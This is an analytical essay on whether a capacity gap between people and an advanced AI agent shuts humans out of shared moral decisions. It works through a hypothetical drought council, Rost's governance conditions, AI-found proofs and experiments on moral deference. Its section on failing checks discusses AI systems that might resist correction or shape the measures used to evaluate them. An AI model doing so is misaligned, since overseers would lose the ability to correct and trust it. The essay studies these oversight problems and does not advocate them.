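# Epistemic asymmetry between humans and advanced AI, and human participation in moral decisions

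## The question and the ideas it rests on

Epistemic asymmetry is a difference between parties in what they know or can understand. It exists between doctors and patients, and between jurors and the forensic chemists who testify, and societies manage it with measures such as second opinions and cross-examination. An advanced AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts on its own over many steps and reasons better than people across most subjects, could create an asymmetry that these measures cannot manage. If such agents take part in moral decisions with people, the people might keep every right to speak but be unable to follow an agent's reasoning, find a fault in it or change the result.

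Philosophers have only recently taken up this possibility, and they mostly draw on older theories of fair discussion, expert rule, and what it is to wrong someone as a knower. People in such an arrangement might suffer an injustice, or they might be in the ordinary position of anyone who takes good advice. Some philosophers deny that a machine could be a party to a moral discussion at all.

### Ten seats and one reservoir

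A hypothetical valley town is in the third year of a drought, and its reservoir holds too little water for the hospital, the farms along the river and a protected wetland. The town hands the decision to a council of nine residents and one AI agent. The residents include a nurse from the dialysis ward, two farmers, a retired accountant and a woman who has counted birds on the wetland for thirty years. All ten members may speak, ask questions and make proposals. They try to reach agreement, and if they can't, they vote, with one vote each. Engineers can tell them how much water a dialysis ward uses, but they can't settle by measurement how many farms would be too many to ruin to keep the wetland alive.

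After some weeks the AI agent proposes a division that none of the nine had thought of, with more water for the wetland than even the birdwatcher had asked for. When they ask why, it gives a short explanation that sounds reasonable but simplifies a very long chain of reasoning.

The case assumes that the AI agent is honest, shares its data, and is trying to find the division that is right for the valley as a whole. It also assumes that the agent reasons better than any of the nine about hydrology and ethics, in that it notices more considerations, contradicts itself less and foresees more of each division's consequences. The agent can still be wrong, and it need not be conscious or have a stake in the water. These assumptions are deliberately generous, because an AI agent that lied, or secretly worked for the farms' creditors, would shut the residents out by familiar means. Rost (2026), in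 *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, makes a similar assumption about an imagined superintelligent authority, on the ground that questions about how to govern with such a system are moot if it pursues goals of its own.

In late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with Claude, the company's AI, and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Moral questions have no proof checker, so these results don't settle whether any current system reasons better than people about who should get the water.

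### Information, expertise and capacity

Several gaps could separate the AI agent from the residents. It may have read the meter on every farm pump while they have not. That is an asymmetry of information, and disclosure closes it, though disclosure can be hard to get. Rost discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, even though its developer kept the method a trade secret. The court required only written warnings about the tool's limits. Yet nothing in COMPAS was beyond human understanding. It is a simple statistical model, and later research found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers who were given very little information.

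The AI agent may also know groundwater hydrology, which none of the nine council members has studied. Training closes an asymmetry of expertise like this one, or the council can hire a hydrologist. Rost gives the example of a central bank. Few legislators could set an interest rate themselves, but with help from staff economists they can tell whether the bank has met its inflation target, weigh its officials' testimony and replace its leadership.

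A capacity gap comes from differing powers of reasoning, so documents and training will not close it. Suppose the AI agent's proposal compares the claims of patients, farm families, wetland species and people not yet born across forty thousand possible sequences of rainfall, using a principle of fair risk that takes more steps to state than any person can hold in mind. The residents could study every line for ten years and still be unable to assess it. Hiring an expert would not help, because every expert they could hire has the same human limits. A second AI system might check the first, but then the residents would need some way to judge the second.

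Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, goes further and imagines a superintelligence that tests foundational principles no human has considered and develops ethical models too abstract for people to grasp. Nobody has shown that ethics contains anything so far beyond human understanding. Lu also treats an ethics that humans cannot comprehend as a sign that superintelligence has arrived, which comes close to making it true by definition that a superintelligence's ethics would be incomprehensible to us.

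Rost argues that the capacity gap is a new problem because it disables all the usual checks at once. Normally, one check can make up for the weakness of another. A secretive central bank, for example, may still have to answer to a legislative committee, and politicians can still replace its leadership. But all these checks depend on the overseers' ability to judge performance for themselves, which requires what he calls cognitive comparability, a rough parity of mind between those who govern and those they govern. Without it, the overseers cannot evaluate what the institution discloses or tell a good answer from a bad one, and they may not know when to impose a sanction.

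Rost calls an asymmetry "radical" when it degrades the mechanisms that work under milder ones. This weakens his argument, because radical asymmetry then degrades them by definition. His cases do support the narrower point that disclosure and expert help depend on someone on the weaker side being able to evaluate the information they provide. Whether real AI systems will exceed everyone's ability to evaluate what they say is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by topic. For example, the residents might follow the AI agent's reasoning about the hospital but not about the wetland.

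### What a fair discussion asks for

The council is supposed to engage in shared moral deliberation, a discussion in which the parties exchange reasons to settle together what ought to be done. Bargaining and threats don't count as deliberation in this sense. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas separates communicative action, in which people try to convince one another, from strategic action. Epoché Magazine's *On The Validity of Normative Life* (2023) summarises strategic action as working through threat or reward. A farmer who explains that an orchard takes ten years to regrow is giving the council a reason. If he threatens to close the packing shed and put forty people out of work unless he gets his water, he is acting strategically.

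Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, ties the validity of moral norms to this kind of exchange. A norm is valid only if everyone concerned could agree to it as a participant in a practical discussion. He faults Immanuel Kant for supposing that one person could apply this test alone by imagining everyone else's position. An AI agent might do this far better than Kant's solitary reasoner, by modeling all nine residents and working out what each would accept. The word "could" in the principle seems to leave room for this, but Habermas also insists that nobody else can supply an individual's "yes" or "no".

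For the rules of the discussion he draws on the legal theorist Robert Alexy. Feteris (2003), in *The Rationality of Legal Discourse in Habermas's Discourse Theory*, sets them out, and in plain words they come to this:

- Anyone with the competence to speak and act may take part.
- Anyone may question any claim, introduce any claim, and express attitudes, desires and needs.
- Nobody may use coercion, from inside the discussion or outside it, to keep a speaker from exercising these rights.

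Another rule allows speakers to assert only what they really believe. Feteris notes that real discussions can at most approximate these rules. Habermas thinks that people already take the rules for granted whenever they argue in earnest, and that this makes the rules a fair standard for criticising their actual discussions.

The water council does well by Alexy's rules. Nobody silences the nurse, and the birdwatcher can question anything she likes. The rule about competence sets a threshold, which all nine residents meet, but no limit on how far one participant's competence may exceed the others'.

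Equal participation requires more than the rules do. It means having the same standing as others to raise issues, give and demand reasons, object, and affect the outcome. Alexy's list leaves out effect on the outcome. Habermas includes it by requiring agreement that comes from the force of the better reasons. The council has trouble meeting this requirement. A resident who votes for the AI agent's division because the agent is usually right agrees with it, but not because of the reasons for it, which she has never grasped. A resident who votes against the division and has nothing to say that bears on the agent's argument still has his vote, but he is no longer taking part in the deliberation.

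### A right to speak and an effect on the result

A formal right does not always bring effective influence, even when no AI is involved. Rost describes the European Union's yellow card procedure, which lets national parliaments object that a draft law belongs at a lower level of government. If objections amounting to a third of the allotted votes arrive within eight weeks, the European Commission must review the draft, but it may then keep the text unchanged. Parliaments first reached that threshold in 2012, when twelve objected to a proposal on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but it cited a lack of political support among the member governments in the Council and did not accept the parliaments' objections.

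Those parliaments could understand the draft but lacked the power to stop it. The residents on the water council hold nine of the ten votes, so they can overrule the AI agent whenever they choose, but they may not be able to tell when they should. Rost argues more generally that a formal power to override a superintelligent authority is not enough if people lack the practical capacity to use it. If the council overruled the AI agent at random, it would have power over the result, but its members' reasons would play no part in it.

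A sensible test of effective influence is whether a resident, if she had a good objection, could work out that she had it, put it to the others and see it change the division. She doesn't have to get her way, since someone who hears a better argument, understands it and gives in has lost nothing she was entitled to. Under an asymmetry of information or expertise, a resident who fails this test today may pass it next month, after the documents arrive or the hydrologist has finished explaining. Under a capacity gap, she may still fail it even after she has the documents and the explanation.

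### Whether an AI agent can be a party at all

All of this treats the AI agent as a member of the council, but philosophers dispute whether a machine could be one. Lu proposes three conditions for an AI system to have an ethics of its own rather than one its designers gave it. It must be capable of moral reasoning, which includes deriving the principles it should live by as well as applying principles it has received. It must have moral intentionality, meaning that it intends to do what is right based on those principles. And it must be capable of moral reflection, which means revising its own framework when it finds inconsistencies, not just adjusting its outputs to earn more reward in training.

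Lu's conditions concern what a system can do and leave out consciousness. The supporting analogy comes from board games. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers could explain the win by brute search and a human-written evaluation function. AlphaGo, which later beat the best human Go players, found strategies that professionals began to study, and it became natural to credit the program with some insight. If imposed rules similarly fail to explain a system's moral conduct one day, Lu argues, the simplest explanation will be that the ethics is the system's own. A perfect mimic remains conceivable, but scientists do not normally wait to rule out every conceivable mimic before they settle on the best explanation.

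The analogy with Go is weak in one respect, because moral judgments have no equivalent of winning the game, which can show that a strange move was good. Even after the drought ends, the nine residents would have no score to show whether the judgment was right. Lu also holds that current language models fail the conditions, partly because they produce moral sentences by predicting the next token. But that reason would also count against the mathematical proofs they produce the same way, and computers have checked such proofs and found them correct. The question of whose principles the models are following is a better reason for doubt.

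A more radical doubt starts from the American philosopher Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to take on a commitment. Someone who says that a pipe is pure copper is also committed to what follows from that, such as that the pipe conducts electricity and is not aluminium, and owes reasons to anyone who challenges the claim. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to leave, has not grasped what the words commit a speaker to. A parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things asserts nothing, though it may be entirely reliable and people can learn from it as they learn from a thermometer.

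Many writers on AI ethics hold that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for its outputs. If asserting something requires being answerable for it, then a machine cannot assert anything, and so it cannot testify or give anyone a reason. This creates a "testimony gap", in which a machine's output gives nobody grounds for belief or action unless a human vouches for it. The AI agent would then also fail one of Habermas's conditions, that participants must mean what they say.

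The argument depends mostly on the premise about responsibility. One defence of this premise holds that blame and punishment make sense only for beings whose remorse and suffering others can recognise in a face and a body, though even philosophers who favour it concede that it is controversial. Lu points out that people ordinarily judge one another as moral agents by conduct, responsiveness to reasons and the ability to justify and revise. But Lu leaves open whether an AI system that meets the three conditions would be responsible for anything. Both positions can therefore be true, since an AI agent might have an ethics of its own and still be unable to answer for what it says.

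*Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value? (2023)* reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to reciprocity. It argues that moral duties hold between parties who share authority and could in principle change places, and that AI cannot share such duties with humans because it will never be constituted as they are. Its main support is that machines do not justify their actions by moral norms in the way people do. That may be true of machines so far, but it is weak evidence that AI will never be constituted as humans are.

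Suppose the argument from Brandom is right anyway, so the council has nine members and the AI is an instrument. If the AI produces an argument that a resident can check line by line, nobody has to vouch for it, because a resident who checks the argument and accepts it can put it forward as her own. Vouching matters when nobody can check the argument, which is the situation a capacity gap produces. Say the accountant vouches for the proposal because of the system's record in other valleys. When one of the farmers asks why the wetland should get so much, she cannot tell him. He now faces a claim that nobody in the room can examine, including the accountant, so his difficulty is much the same as before. Treating the AI as an instrument does change who has to answer for the claim. The AI has no claim to a seat and nobody can lodge a complaint against it, so if the farmer has been wronged, the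 responsibility lies with the people who built the system, the accountant who vouched for it, or the town that brought it to the table.

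## How a gap in understanding can shut people out of a moral discussion

The capacity gap is easiest to notice when the farmer asks why the wetland should get so much and hears no reason he can examine. It also affects the council's work before anyone asks for a reason and long after the vote. The members have to choose what to discuss, offer reasons and understand each other's, object, weigh the claims, decide, and later review the decision. The residents could lose their part in some of these stages without realising it.

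### Setting the agenda and offering reasons

Anyone on the council may propose a way to divide the water, but there are millions of possible divisions and the members have time to discuss five or six. The AI agent can compare far more than they can, so it would be sensible for them to ask it for a shortlist. Suppose it leaves off every plan that pays farmers to let a field lie fallow for a year, because each scores slightly worse than something else on the list. One of the farmers might have fought for such a plan. He can ask what the agent left out, but it left out several million divisions, so he would have to think of fallow payments himself to ask about them.

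Committee chairs have always had this kind of power, but their colleagues can usually guess what is missing from the list because they could have drawn it up themselves.

The residents can still offer reasons, but the agent may examine them much faster than the residents can examine anything it says. Something similar happened in mathematics on November 20, 2026, the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a rival proof, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and that another expert had been reading for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found in it with the help of AI models, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). On the council, the accountant might spend a weekend on a plan and receive a list of its faults before she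 has finished presenting it. The list is useful to her, but she has no way to do the same for the agent's plans.

The number of arguments can shut people out even when no single argument is too hard for them. On October 6, 2026, the AI company OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*). One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her, and she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. If the council's agent sent three hundred amendments overnight, each with a clear two-page argument, the residents could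 only skim them or pick a few. They could tell the agent to slow down, but that would not help them with an argument that is too hard for them at any speed.

### Hidden reasoning and incomprehensible reasoning

Suppose the residents ask for the agent's full reasoning and cannot follow what they get. One possible cause is opacity, meaning the reasoning is hidden but people could understand it if they saw it. The developer may keep it secret, or it may exist only inside the system, as billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read. The other possible cause is incomprehensibility, meaning people could not follow the reasoning even if they saw all of it. These are Rost's definitions. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, an essay on government by algorithm, calls incomprehensibility "opacity" and uses "hiddenness" for the covert collection and use of people's data.

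Better tools could remove opacity, but people might still be unable to understand the reasoning. Rost notes that researchers can already identify individual features inside large models but cannot yet explain whole decisions, and he treats the rest as an engineering problem. Even if a perfect tool printed the agent's reasoning about the water in plain English, people couldn't follow it if it compared forty thousand sequences of rainfall under a principle that nobody can hold in mind. A judge's 200-page opinion is also difficult, but Rost thinks a diligent reader can get through it because judge and reader have the same sort of mind.

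He expects that a superintelligent system would usually be incomprehensible to humans. He argues that if it governs better because it can think in ways humans cannot, it would lose that advantage by reasoning only in ways they can follow. This argument overlooks that people often recognise good answers they would never have found. For example, the agent's odd division might be based on the fact that water released into the wetland in March seeps into the wells that the farms pump from in August. None of the nine had noticed this, but any of them could understand it in a minute. When an explanation fails, however, the residents may be unable to tell whether a better one exists.

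People can also know what a system is for without being able to follow how it works. Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse. People used to stock warehouses by storing similar products together, and anyone could find their way around. Amazon's "chaotic storage" software gives each incoming item a barcode and sends it to whatever shelf has room, so very different products sit side by side. To fill an order, a worker needs the software to plot a route. The workers understand that the purpose is efficiency and may well approve of it, but no human could keep track of all the barcodes and free shelves.

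Danaher worries that the same could happen with public decisions, where he thinks people need to understand more than an algorithm's purpose. Citizens who know only that an algorithm picks out likely tax evaders cannot question the factors it relies on. He thinks they must be able to question those factors, even if not in every detail, before the state can legitimately coerce them based on the result.

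The warehouse is an easier case than the council, because a worker who reaches the shelf can see whether the toaster is there. The AI agent's proposal is meant to be fair to the whole valley, but all ten members wanted that before the meeting began, and the residents can't judge from that aim whether this division is fair. The warehouse is also hard to understand only because it involves so many items. A child could follow the rule for any one item, which is to put it where it fits, but nobody can follow all the placements together. A moral argument might likewise have too many steps for people to follow, or it might contain single steps that they cannot grasp.

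### Objecting, weighing, deciding and reviewing

A resident who cannot follow the agent's reasoning can still object to its conclusion. The nurse might say that it can't be right to give a marsh more water than its defender requested. The agent will have an answer, but she will have the same trouble judging that answer as she had with the original reasoning.

The nurse could challenge the agent's short explanation instead, but a short explanation may not correspond to the reasoning behind it, even when nobody is lying. In 2026, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and supplied both a written proof and a proof in Lean. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two did not correspond. Finding an error in the written proof would therefore not have refuted the Lean proof. Similarly, the nurse might refute the agent's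 explanation without learning anything about the proposal.

When people weigh competing claims, they usually rely on a few rules, such as treating the sick first. Fly (2025), in *The Ethical Event Horizon*, suggests that people use such rules to compress complicated situations, because they can hold only about four items in working memory. A superintelligent system might not need to do this. If so, it could weigh a thousand considerations directly, and there would be no rule to give people who asked which one it had followed.

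Fly's larger claim is that a being's intelligence limits which ethical implications it can understand at all, but his evidence is weak. In one experiment he cites, limits on working memory under time pressure cut the share of utilitarian choices, which aim at the greatest total benefit, from 93 percent to 70. This shows that strain changes moral judgments, but not that it makes them worse, unless the utilitarian choice was the right one. Norms also do more than save memory. A rule that the hospital comes first lets the farmers plan and lets the nurse complain if the council breaks it.

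Because the residents cannot work out whether the wetland's share of the water is fair, by the time of the vote they may instead be discussing whether the agent is usually right, whether the other valleys were like theirs, and whether the accountant is too easily impressed. These are real questions that they can discuss as equals, but they are no longer discussing how to share the water. If they must decide by Friday, they also have no time to find out whether the argument is too difficult for them or just takes a long time to follow.

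A year later the council looks back. The hospital never ran short, the wetland survived and one farm went bankrupt. The residents can see these results without help, and they would have noticed if dialysis patients had died, but they cannot see what would have happened under another division. Rost adds that a vastly more capable system may change the conditions it works in, which makes comparison harder, and may foresee and shape the measures by which people judge it. An honest agent would not manipulate the measures, but it might be the only member able to tell whether the number of farms still in business is a good measure of how farm families are doing. The residents would then have to ask the agent how to review its own work.

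### Checks that fail together

In an ordinary council, a resident who misses a mistake in the explanation may catch it at a later stage, when a neighbour objects or the results come in. Rost's argument about government suggests why a capacity gap would undo this. He holds that theories of government assume the people involved have comparable cognitive abilities, and leave this unstated because it has always been true among humans. John Rawls's standard of public reason requires political justifications that citizens can follow. Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody has an uncontrolled power to interfere with them arbitrarily, and to control such a power they must be able to tell when interference is arbitrary. Joseph Raz's account of authority assumes that people can judge an authority's record.

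Rost tests the assumption by imagining an AI system far more capable than any human institution. The system has a limited mandate that people can override and must periodically renew. He sets six conditions, applies each to a human institution first, and treats failure to meet any one of them as enough to reject the arrangement.

| Condition | What it requires | Human institution | What a remedy would take |
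|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the justification for its power | Risk scores in criminal sentencing | New theory |
| Accountability | It discloses what it does, answers for it and faces consequences | Central banks | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators and later emergency powers | Technical progress, though he calls this contested |
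| Non-domination | People can contest and control its power | The European Commission | New theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | The EU's yellow card procedure | Better institutional design |
| Institutional resilience | Its failure does not bring down everything else | Financial regulation after 2008 | Better institutional design |

Rost calls a gap in ability bounded when overseers can still evaluate performance for themselves, as legislators can with a central bank, and radical when they no longer can. He draws no sharp line between the two. Under a radical gap, checks like those on the bank, which normally make up for one another, would all weaken for the same reason.

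He finds the same pattern among the six conditions. Public reason requires people who can comprehend the system's reasoning, accountability requires people who can evaluate its performance, and non-domination requires people who can contest its decisions. These are versions of one ability, so losing it damages legitimacy, accountability and non-domination together. The other conditions fail for different reasons. Corrigibility, for example, worked with Cincinnatus, who became dictator of Rome in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. He lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't. Nobody has shown how to guarantee the same of an AI system capable enough to resist.

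Rost thinks that institutional design could fix two of the failures. One is that a successful system tends to take over more and more, because legislatures give it further work, crises require quick action, and the limits of its mandate are unclear. Independent reviewers could enforce those limits. The other is dependence on a single system. Having several systems check one another might reduce it. He sees no such fix for legitimacy and non-domination. Existing theory doesn't explain what it means to justify a decision to people who cannot understand the justification, or to control a party that permanently outperforms them.

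Rost seems to put accountability in the wrong group. If legislators cannot judge testimony because it is incomprehensible, a better tool for reading the system will not help them, just as it would not help citizens assess the system's legitimacy. Rost partly concedes this when he says that his label may understate the problem. He also considers the objection that his test is rigged, because a system that by definition exceeds human understanding is bound to fail conditions taken from democratic theory. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same conditions, which is true but does not show that any radically superior system could pass. His better reply is that the failures expose something the theories had taken for granted, whether or not one accepts the verdict.

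### Two proofs and how far people understand them

Mathematicians in 2026 rely on reasoning that computers have checked but people have not always understood. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers generally do the checking because there are so many steps, and the person running the check does not need to know what the proof is about.

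People can sometimes quickly understand reasoning that an AI system produced. In November the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The result rules out enormous quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions about random data. PSI's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof, according to the company's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). The proof has a complete Lean version, and human experts have also gone through it and understood it, as Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). Specialists could follow a proof they had not found themselves, which counts against the idea that people cannot understand reasoning they could not have produced.

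The Riemann proof has gone more slowly. Alpöge released it as 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, with no paper for people to read. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version runs to some 60,000 pages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a second, independently written checker went through all 1,484,729 declarations the results depend on and found no errors. Yet the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

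Mathematicians have since made progress. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which showed that most of the original length was unnecessary. The overall plan is also fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) sets it out in three sentences and fourteen components. The plan is to prove one hard estimate about sums over prime numbers, then derive the hypothesis from it through two well-understood transformations.

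The estimate is the part of the proof that people do not yet understand. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page working guide with the help of three AI systems, but it rests the estimate on thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation on December 2 but left an arithmetic bound underived. The day before, hundreds of mathematicians had crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk on the proof, the subject of Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Two weeks after the release, people know how the argument goes and why the ending follows, but they still rely on the computer for the hardest part.

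Anyone can download every line of the proof, so it is not opaque, and experts are making progress on it, so it may not be incomprehensible either. Torres notes that Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years. Mathematicians can wait that long, but the residents need a division of the water before the reservoir runs dry. An argument that people might understand by 2030 is as useless to them now as one that nobody will ever understand.

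People disagree about whether the missing understanding matters in mathematics. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes a widespread feeling that proofs were always a proxy for the real goal of human understanding. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something people can share and gain insight from, and by that definition the 17 million lines are not a proof. The disagreement is partly about the word "proof", and the Riemann hypothesis is true either way. The council has more at stake, because its members are supposed to settle the matter by exchanging reasons. The farmer could not learn from a certificate why he ought to lose his orchard, only that he ought to.

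### Moral claims have no proof checker

The council could not get a certificate anyway, because a proof checker needs fixed rules of inference, accepted starting points and an exact statement of the claim. Rubinstein confirmed that the Riemann results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, but ethics has no such list of axioms. Some residents think the wetland matters for its own sake, others think it matters because people enjoy it, and no computation will decide between these views.

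Even in mathematics, a person has to read the twenty-odd lines that state the theorems in Lean, because no machine can check that they mean what mathematicians mean by them. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* works through this point clause by clause. The Lean lines are short, and mathematicians already agreed on what the hypothesis says. The council's corresponding lines would define a fair division, and agreeing on that definition would be most of the members' work.

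A computer could still check whether a division follows from stated moral premises, and measurements could test the agent's forecasts of river levels. The residents can therefore challenge both the premises and the forecasts, even if they cannot follow the derivation. A farmer, for example, can reject the premise that ten pairs of nesting herons make up for a ruined orchard. But a premise that looks harmless can have consequences nobody foresees, and the residents may need the agent to tell them which premise produced the result they dislike.

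The residents can judge the steps between the premises and the result only by the agent's record and their own sense of whether the result is acceptable. A mathematician who does not understand a proof can still rely on a check that anyone with a computer can repeat. The residents have no check as good, so the same gap in understanding would leave them more dependent on the AI than it leaves mathematicians. This matters only if some moral arguments are as deep as the Riemann proof, and that proof is not evidence that any are.

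### Breaking the reasoning into small steps

Perhaps people can understand anything if someone breaks it into small enough steps. Proof checkers have made this more plausible. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how mathematicians can now split a problem into chunks, solve each one and reassemble them with confidence that every piece is correct.

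Checking a proof with software can also deepen understanding. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that the mathematician Peter Scholze finished a proof so convoluted that he doubted he could rebuild it in his head, and that he asked whether the proof assistant Lean could check it. The process forced him to understand his own argument more precisely, according to Breaking Math's *The Mathematicians Who Bet Their Careers on a Microsoft Side Project*.

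Breaking an argument into small steps guarantees that people can check it, but not that they can understand it. A person who could read and approve one of the Riemann proof's 1,484,729 declarations every minute, for two thousand hours a year, would finish in a little over twelve years. A thousand people sharing the work could finish within a week. Somebody would then have approved every step, but quite possibly nobody would know why the hypothesis is true. Understanding an argument also requires seeing how its steps fit together, and making the steps smaller leaves more of them to connect.

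People get around the limit of about four items by grouping several ideas into one. A number theorist can think about the zeta function because years of training have turned it into a single item. The shorter Lean version and the three-sentence outline suggest that people may be able to group the steps of the Riemann proof in the same way. Grouping may not work for every argument, however. Logicians have known since the 1930s that any formal system rich enough for arithmetic has some short theorems whose proofs in that system are all enormously long.

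Moral reasoning is also harder to break into steps than mathematics. A proof is valid if every step is valid, but the steps of a moral argument usually carry some doubt, and the doubt adds up. If an argument has two hundred independent steps, each 99 percent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 13 percent. Weighing is also hard to divide because it requires judging a total that does not appear in any single step. A farmer might repeatedly agree to give up one more percent of his water, because one percent would not ruin him, and eventually lose his farm.

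An explanation in small steps would let the residents follow the reasoning about the marsh and the wells, and much that looks incomprehensible may only be badly explained. Small steps would help less with an argument if nobody can group them into something a person can keep in mind. The residents might spend weeks on an argument before finding out which kind it is.

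## How people come to defer to AI on moral questions

The residents may decide that weeks of study aren't worth it and approve the AI agent's division after a few questions, because last year's worked well. This is moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because another party holds it, without understanding the reasons for it. It doesn't require a capacity gap. Any resident could understand the point about the marsh and the wells in a minute, but residents who have stopped asking for reasons won't hear it.

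Deference might also reinforce itself. When the residents defer to the agent because it seems wiser, they get less practice at weighing the hospital against the farms, and their arguments get worse. The other members then ask for those arguments less often, and the agent seems wiser still by comparison. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this loss of ability "moral deskilling". Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, compare it to losing one's sense of direction by relying on GPS. They argue that no new skill could make up for losing the ability to judge morally, whereas someone who can no longer read a map may have learned something more useful instead.

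Psychologists have tested some steps of this loop with thousands of people but have hardly tested other steps. Each experiment below tests a single step, mostly on people who answered alone at a screen, so the experiments provide little evidence about how a council would change over several years.

### How people rate moral advice from AI

There is no answer key for scoring moral advice, so researchers ask people how good it seems. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) reports that people rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o above advice from a representative sample of humans, and above that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) notes that GPT-4o may have been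 trained on some of those columns.

To avoid this problem, Meincke and his co-authors used twenty Ethicist dilemmas that appeared after the release of GPT-4, the model they tested. They also gave the model one of Appiah's replies to help it match his style. Their pilot study had 187 participants, including 69 business students and a panel of 18 academics and clergy. When people saw one piece of advice at a time, without knowing its source, they found the AI's about as useful as Appiah's. When asked to choose between the two, they picked the AI's 57 percent of the time. The academics and clergy picked it 55.5 percent of the time, but the panel was so small that this could easily be chance.

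People are much less keen on the idea of AI moral advice than on the advice itself. In the main experiment of 642 people, one group saw only the dilemmas and preferred to hear from an AI in 27 percent of cases. A second group read both pieces of advice with their sources labelled and chose the AI's in 47 percent of cases. A third group read the advice without labels and chose the AI's in 54 percent. Some of the difference between the first two groups may come from the wording of the question, because the researchers asked the first group whose advice they wanted and the second which advice was more useful. The seven-point difference between the second and third groups is better evidence of distrust, since only the labels differed.

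In four preregistered studies with 2,604 people, Myers and Everett (2025) also found that participants were more averse to moral advice from AI than from humans. People distrusted the AI most when it based its advice on utilitarian principles, according to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*. The council's agent might therefore meet the most resistance when it proposes ruining one farm for the good of the valley.

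People may rate AI's moral evaluations highly partly because they are well written. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing who had produced them, and the adults rated GPT-4's above undergraduates'. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to that study, attributes the result to the model's style. High ratings matter because people are more likely to take advice from someone they perceive as an expert, whether or not the person is one, as Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* notes.

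### Whether the advice changes people's judgments

People often follow advisers they distrust, so distrust doesn't reliably protect them. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 189 people in the UK six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. Participants read four sentences of advice that favoured either keeping the promise or taking the money. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy. People considered the philosopher more reliable, yet the label made no detectable difference to their answers. Those who read the selfish advice answered roughly 13 points closer to the selfish option on a 100-point scale.

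People also followed advice from an AI that had already given them bad answers. In a second experiment, 490 people first tried out an AI adviser that gave either useful or useless answers. The useless version told someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and buy potted plants. People rated this version very poorly, but when it then gave sensible-looking advice about a dilemma, they followed it about as much as people followed the useful version.

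The third experiment, with 663 people, tested whether the AI's reasons affect people's answers. The AI always recommended the selfish option, and it gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated. On a scale from -50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic), the average answer fell from 25 to 17 among people who read good reasons or none, with no detectable difference between the two groups. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points towards the altruistic option. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it.

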